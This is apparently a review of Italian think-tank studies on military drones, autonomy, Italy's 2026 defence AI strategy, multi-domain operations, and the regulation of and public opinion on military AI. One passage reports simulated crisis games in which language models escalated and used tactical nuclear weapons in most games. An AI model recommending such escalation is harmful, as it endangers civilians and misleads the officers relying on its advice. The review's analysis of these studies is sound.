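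The best reply is to treat autonomy in flying separately from autonomy in firing. A UCAS that loses contact could still navigate, avoid missiles and return home by itself, so autonomy would be useful even if every attack needed approval. A person could also approve a strike on a fixed target before take-off, and Bronk's chapter suggests that such strikes are the easiest to carry out without a link. An adjunct would usually have a pilot nearby, and the short link between them is probably harder to jam than one to a distant ground station.

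Approving a target in advance works for a bridge or an air base, although civilians may arrive after the approval. It doesn't work for moving targets or for air-to-air combat when the aircraft is out of contact, where Calcagno and Marrone see some of the greatest benefits of autonomy. The study recommends both keeping a person in the loop and getting the full military value of the aircraft, but for those missions a government would have to choose between them.

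The 2020 drone study was clearer about the human role. The machine would find and follow the target, and a person would decide whether to engage. In the 2023 conclusions, a person would set the rules but might be absent when the aircraft fired. Nones co-wrote both sets of conclusions.

### How the forecasts have held up

The study was right to put adjuncts first. When it was published, five companies were competing for the American programme. The US Air Force chose two of them, Anduril and General Atomics, in April 2024, and both flew prototypes in the second half of 2025.

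Turkey has developed uncrewed combat jets faster than expected. Can Kasapoğlu, a Turkish defence analyst, wrote in the study that jets such as Baykar's Kizilelma would show their chief military value in the late 2030s or early 2040s, flying with Turkey's planned KAAN fighter. In November 2025, a Kizilelma shot down a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided missile. Australia's Ghost Bat, also designed to fly with crewed fighters, destroyed a target in a similar test the following month. Neither test involved a target that could fight back, and Kasapoğlu's date was for operations with KAAN. Still, an uncrewed jet that can already fire air-to-air missiles could be useful well before then.

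In June 2025, before GCAP had produced a UCAS, Leonardo formed an equally owned joint venture with Turkey's Baykar, based in Italy, to develop uncrewed aircraft. Marrone and Nones had allowed for bilateral projects alongside GCAP, but they discussed only European countries and Japan as partners. The venture gives Leonardo access to an uncrewed combat jet that already flies, whereas Italy's earlier demonstrators never led to one. It may also leave Italy dependent on Turkish designs, although Marrone and Nones wanted the country to keep some technological sovereignty in this field.

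They were also right to be unsure whether Italy, Japan and Britain would develop adjuncts together. When the three countries' companies launched Edgewing, a joint venture to design the crewed aircraft, in June 2025, the partners had not agreed on a common adjunct. The Baykar venture gives Italy another option if the partners develop adjuncts separately, but a Turkish-designed adjunct would still have to exchange sensitive data with the GCAP fighter. It would also need consent from the United States to work with the F-35, and the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme after Turkey bought Russian air defences.

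Calcagno judged that the technology for full autonomy was still far behind, based on an anonymous interview and a 2008 RUSI paper. This forecast has held up least well. According to a note in Bronk's chapter of the same study, the technical barriers to Western UCAS had fallen long before. In September 2023, three months before the study was published, an AI system flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one in California. The US Air Force made this public in April 2024, but *Above and Beyond* (Calcagno and Marrone 2024), the Italian summary published that July, kept the original judgement.

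The modified F-16 carried safety pilots, and flying a dogfight is a smaller step than planning and completing a whole combat mission alone. But AI could already do one of the most demanding parts of a fighter pilot's job when the study described the technology as distant. Governments may therefore have to settle the question of the human in the loop much sooner than the study implied, which makes the confusion over it more serious.

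### Small drones again

Small drones remain a problem. In a June 2026 document, the Ministero della Difesa (2026) describes portable systems for use against commercial drones and drones built from commercial parts. These systems find a drone by scanning for the radio signals that control it, and can then jam it or attack its communications protocol. This is useful against an ordinary drone, but as Sabatino and Pettinari explained in 2020, a drone on a stored route needs no control signal. Russia and Ukraine have also flown large numbers of drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect.

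Power stations and refineries are especially difficult to defend against such drones because they cannot be moved or hidden, and a drone shot down above one may still start a fire. Private companies often operate these sites, so the question of who has the authority to stop a hostile drone, which Sabatino and Nones raised in 2020, is even more pressing there than at a military base.

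## What does it say about AI in Italy's armed forces?

The programme's main work on this subject is *Intelligenza artificiale e Difesa italiana: sfide e opportunità* ("Artificial intelligence and Italian defence: challenges and opportunities"), a 26-page paper by Grillo, Marrone and Nones from September 2026. IAI's Italian publications list, *Pubblicazioni*, gives the paper's title, authors and length but doesn't summarise its argument. Nones and Marrone have followed the army's digitalisation since Forza NEC. Grillo took an advanced master's degree in space defence at the French Air and Space Force Academy, according to his IAI page, *Andrea Grillo*.

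The paper appeared eight months after Italy adopted a strategy for military AI. The programme had already written about AI's place in the Italian forces in a February study of multi-domain operations, and one of its advisers, Stefano Silvestri, had published an essay on AI and war.

### The ministry's plans

In the early 2020s Italy saw military AI mainly as a "force enabler", something that makes existing forces more effective. It would improve sensors, automate some tasks, merge data from different sources and help officers make decisions. These uses followed naturally from Forza NEC.

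The 2026 strategy goes further by creating organisations to put AI into use. Guido Crosetto, the defence minister and a former member of IAI's steering committee, approved it on 16 January. According to Carli's *A laboratory to test applications*, the strategy has four strands: operations, organisation, training and research, and industry. It provides for an AI office, a laboratory and a fund for developing technology, and it aims to give Italy technological capabilities of its own.

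Crosetto told the Senate on 9 April that the laboratory would be operational at the end of 2026. He wants it to be a permanent place for testing and integrating AI applications, and eventually a national centre of excellence. The first pilot projects would cover decision support, command, logistics, maintenance and the use of advanced models to help military staffs.

The schedule was tight because in April a committee that Crosetto had set up still had to assess and define the laboratory project, which left less than nine months to design, staff and equip it. The strategy as a whole has a looser timetable. In its short presentation, *Defence Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, the Italian Ministry of Defence promises to start immediately and finish "within a limited timeframe", but names no year.

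The pilot projects also carry very different risks. If a model predicts that a helicopter part is about to fail, engineers can inspect the part, and a mistake usually wastes time or money. A headquarters has much less chance to check a recommendation about which target to strike first, and a mistake could kill people. Success in maintenance would therefore be weak evidence that the same methods are ready for command.

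The Italian Ministry of Defence's digital strategy for 2026–2030, *Strategia digitale della Difesa* (2026), followed on 27 April. It opens with a remark Crosetto made to a parliamentary committee in January 2025, that the availability, integrity, accessibility and protection of data had become central to national security. AI depends on all four of these. For example, a maintenance model is of little use if the repair records are incomplete, and dangerous if an enemy can alter them.

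### Data and command

Data is also the main theme of Calcagno (2026), in *Taking Multi-domain Operations from Theory to Practice*, a six-author study that Calcagno edited. IAI completed the study on 16 January 2026, the day Crosetto approved the AI strategy, so it reflects the programme's thinking before the strategy.

Multi-domain operations coordinate land, sea, air, space and cyber forces through shared data. For example, a satellite might find a missile launcher, a cyber unit might disrupt its communications, and a warship or an army battery might then destroy it. The US Army introduced the concept in 2017, when it feared that Russian missiles could destroy NATO's air defences and headquarters at the start of a war. Italy published its own version in 2022.

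All of Italy's armed forces now see data, and the ability to process and distribute it quickly, as central to such operations. Calcagno concludes that they will need to invest in AI, high-performance computing and cloud services, from the highest headquarters down to units in the field. But AI appears only three times in the study's executive summary, each time in a list with other technologies. None of its eight lines of action is specifically about AI. They include education and training, stronger joint commands and closer cooperation between the armed forces and industry.

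This emphasis seems right, because the biggest obstacle described in the study is organisational. Each service has its own digital projects, and the ministry has to steer them towards a common infrastructure. Italy has had trouble with this before, for example with the army's and the air force's separate counter-drone systems. If the services now build separate AI systems on separate data, a commander may get conflicting advice about the same battle.

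Leonardo supported this study too, and would benefit from much of what it describes. Calcagno names the GCAP fighter, the AW249 attack helicopter, the army's future tank and its new armoured combat vehicles as equipment Italy is designing for multi-domain operations. Leonardo has a part in all four. It is also the company behind the Michelangelo Security Dome, which Calcagno presents as Italy's first attempt to build an integrated network of sensors, platforms and weapons on such a scale. The case for compatible equipment is strong whoever pays for the research. However, designing an infrastructure around one company's products could make it expensive to change supplier later, a problem Leonardo has little reason to raise.

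The army's main project in this field is the "Tactical Bubble", which Calcagno and colleagues cover in a chapter by Calcagno and Pietro Serino, the retired general who advises the programme. The army defines the bubble as a set of measures that protect units, their systems and the connections between them from cyber and electronic attack in a given area. It is also meant to give everyone inside it a better picture of the battle, pass information faster from sensors to weapons, and shorten what soldiers call the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

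The bubble would also require a new "command attitude". Junior commanders would use the better information to act on their own initiative. Senior commanders would compare the results with the plan and intervene only when strictly necessary.

The executive summary of the 2021 volume on NATO warned that digitalisation tends in practice to pull decisions towards the top. Calcagno is right that technology alone will not produce the new attitude, but asking generals to hold back may not be enough either. The army could practise delegating in exercises where senior headquarters lose their connection and junior officers have to carry on without them.

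### Silvestri on control in battle

Silvestri (2026) is more sceptical about both the shared picture and human control in *Intelligenza Artificiale e guerra*. He wrote the essay for a March discussion at CNEL, Italy's national council for economics and labour, and it gives his own views, not the programme's.

Silvestri accepts that AI could technically clear away the "fog of war", the difficulty of knowing what is happening in a battle, as people once hoped. But the enemy will have AI too, he points out, and could use it to corrupt data, overload sensors, plant false information or hide part of the battlefield behind images that the other side cannot decode. This is a serious problem for multi-domain operations, since false data would spread through a well-connected force as quickly as true data.

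Silvestri's argument about human approval is the most useful part of the essay. When an AI system recommends an attack, an officer may have only a few seconds to accept or reject it. An officer who wrongly refuses takes all the blame, while part of the blame for a mistaken attack falls on the machine. This puts the officer under great pressure to approve, so the approval may mean very little. Silvestri had the impression that this sometimes happened in Gaza, where Israeli forces used AI to identify Palestinian fighters and urgency seemed to favour attacking even in uncertain cases. That impression is weak evidence, but the argument about blame does not depend on it.

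He also expects robots to fight and decide most future battles largely on their own. Jamming and cyberattacks will cut communications, and whoever first lets machines act at full speed will force others to follow. Since people may be unable to control a machine during the fighting, they should control it beforehand. Designers can build in limits the machine may never ignore, and commanders can give it careful instructions when planning the battle. Commanders and their staffs would have to understand the machine's language and what Silvestri calls its "personality".

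This is close to the arrangement for combat aircraft that Marrone and Nones described in 2023 as having a human in the loop. Silvestri describes it more accurately, acknowledging that it could leave people with little or no control once the battle begins.

His solution is vulnerable because instructions given in advance depend on the machine recognising what it sees. A machine ordered to attack only tanks, for example, could follow that order and still destroy a bus if the enemy fed it false images. Silvestri's own point about deception is therefore a reason not to rely on prior instructions alone, at least near civilians.

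Silvestri also worries that AI systems tend to escalate conflicts, and cites two experiments with language models. In the first, from 2024, five models tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. He describes them as models that the Pentagon used, but they were general-purpose models. In the second, from February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play out simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and none chose compromise or withdrawal. Silvestri reports 329 games, but Payne ran 21 games with a total of 329 turns.

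The evidence comes from only 21 games, and playing a national leader in a simulation is very different from operating a weapon on a battlefield. The results are more relevant to decision support, where a model could make an aggressive option look reasonable to a tired staff officer. GPT-5.2 sometimes limited its strikes to military targets or avoided cities, while Claude and Gemini treated nuclear weapons as just another legitimate option. Because the models differed, the Italian laboratory would need to test each one, and each new version, before a headquarters relied on its advice.

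Nuclear deterrence is especially sensitive to such differences, because it depends on how each side reads the other's intentions. Silvestri doubts that AI can handle so much ambiguity. He also fears governments will come to believe AI could help them destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. He writes that existing countermeasures seem able to prevent this, but the belief could be dangerous even if false.

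Silvestri wants states to negotiate basic principles for all AI systems, although he thinks agreement is probably impossible for now. Following a Chatham House study, he suggests that governments prepare proposals and lines of communication so they can act quickly if a major crisis makes agreement possible. He also refers to a dispute between the US Department of War and one of its main AI suppliers over how the military could use the supplier's system. He objects to letting either a company or a ministry official set the limits on military use, and would prefer a solution based on the rule of law. Italy would face the same problem if the models in its pilot projects came from private companies.

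### Rules and public opinion

Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on regulation in *Lo stato dell'Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione*, a September 2025 report by Archivio Disarmo, a disarmament research institute, and USPID, a union of scientists for disarmament. They consider the prospects for rules at national, European and international level. The Italian Foreign Ministry helped to pay for the report, as it does for some of IAI's work.

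The two groups mostly ask different questions. The programme's multi-domain study is about how Italy can connect its forces and use data faster than an enemy, while the disarmament researchers ask which military uses of AI the law should allow. Italy could easily follow both groups on logistics and maintenance, where AI can save money without deciding whom to attack.

They differ more clearly on why armed forces want AI. In the multi-domain study, new technology is mainly a response to better-armed enemies and a way to keep an advantage over them. Battistelli and Farruggia argue that battlefield automation also has a political purpose. People in Western democracies have become less willing to accept deaths in war, so governments look for technical ways to fight effectively without losing public support. Both explanations can be true. But if Battistelli and Farruggia are right, better technology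 could make a government more willing to go to war, and a study of military effectiveness alone would miss this.

Many Italians share this concern. Opinion research published in 2025 found widespread opposition to AI in weapon systems. The main reasons were ethical and legal, and went beyond the fear of errors or malfunctions. People worried about who would be responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions, and about governments using force more readily if they no longer risked their own soldiers' lives. Support for international regulation led by the United Nations and the EU was strong.

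These findings also weaken the programme's argument that a human in the loop would reassure the public about combat drones. Having a person approve each attack could make it clearer who is responsible, if the approval is more than a formality. But human approval would not address the second worry, because the aircraft would still have no crew to lose.

The disagreement has practical consequences for the kill chain, the process of finding a target and striking it. The Tactical Bubble would speed up this process, which can save soldiers' lives when the enemy is also aiming at them but can also leave less time to check whether the target is a military one. The army could use some of the time it gains for that check, but under fire it would be tempted to shoot sooner.

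De Robertis (2026), in *La Difesa italiana prepara una legge per cyber e sistemi autonomi*, reported that a draft law on cyber and autonomous systems was due before the Italian cabinet on 4 August. The draft defined a cyberspace of national interest for defence and gave the joint military leadership new operational responsibilities. This would partly provide the clearer legal basis for military cyber operations that Marrone and colleagues wanted in 2021. A national law could also establish who in Italy is responsible for an autonomous weapon, but it could not bind other countries, which is why so many Italians want international rules.
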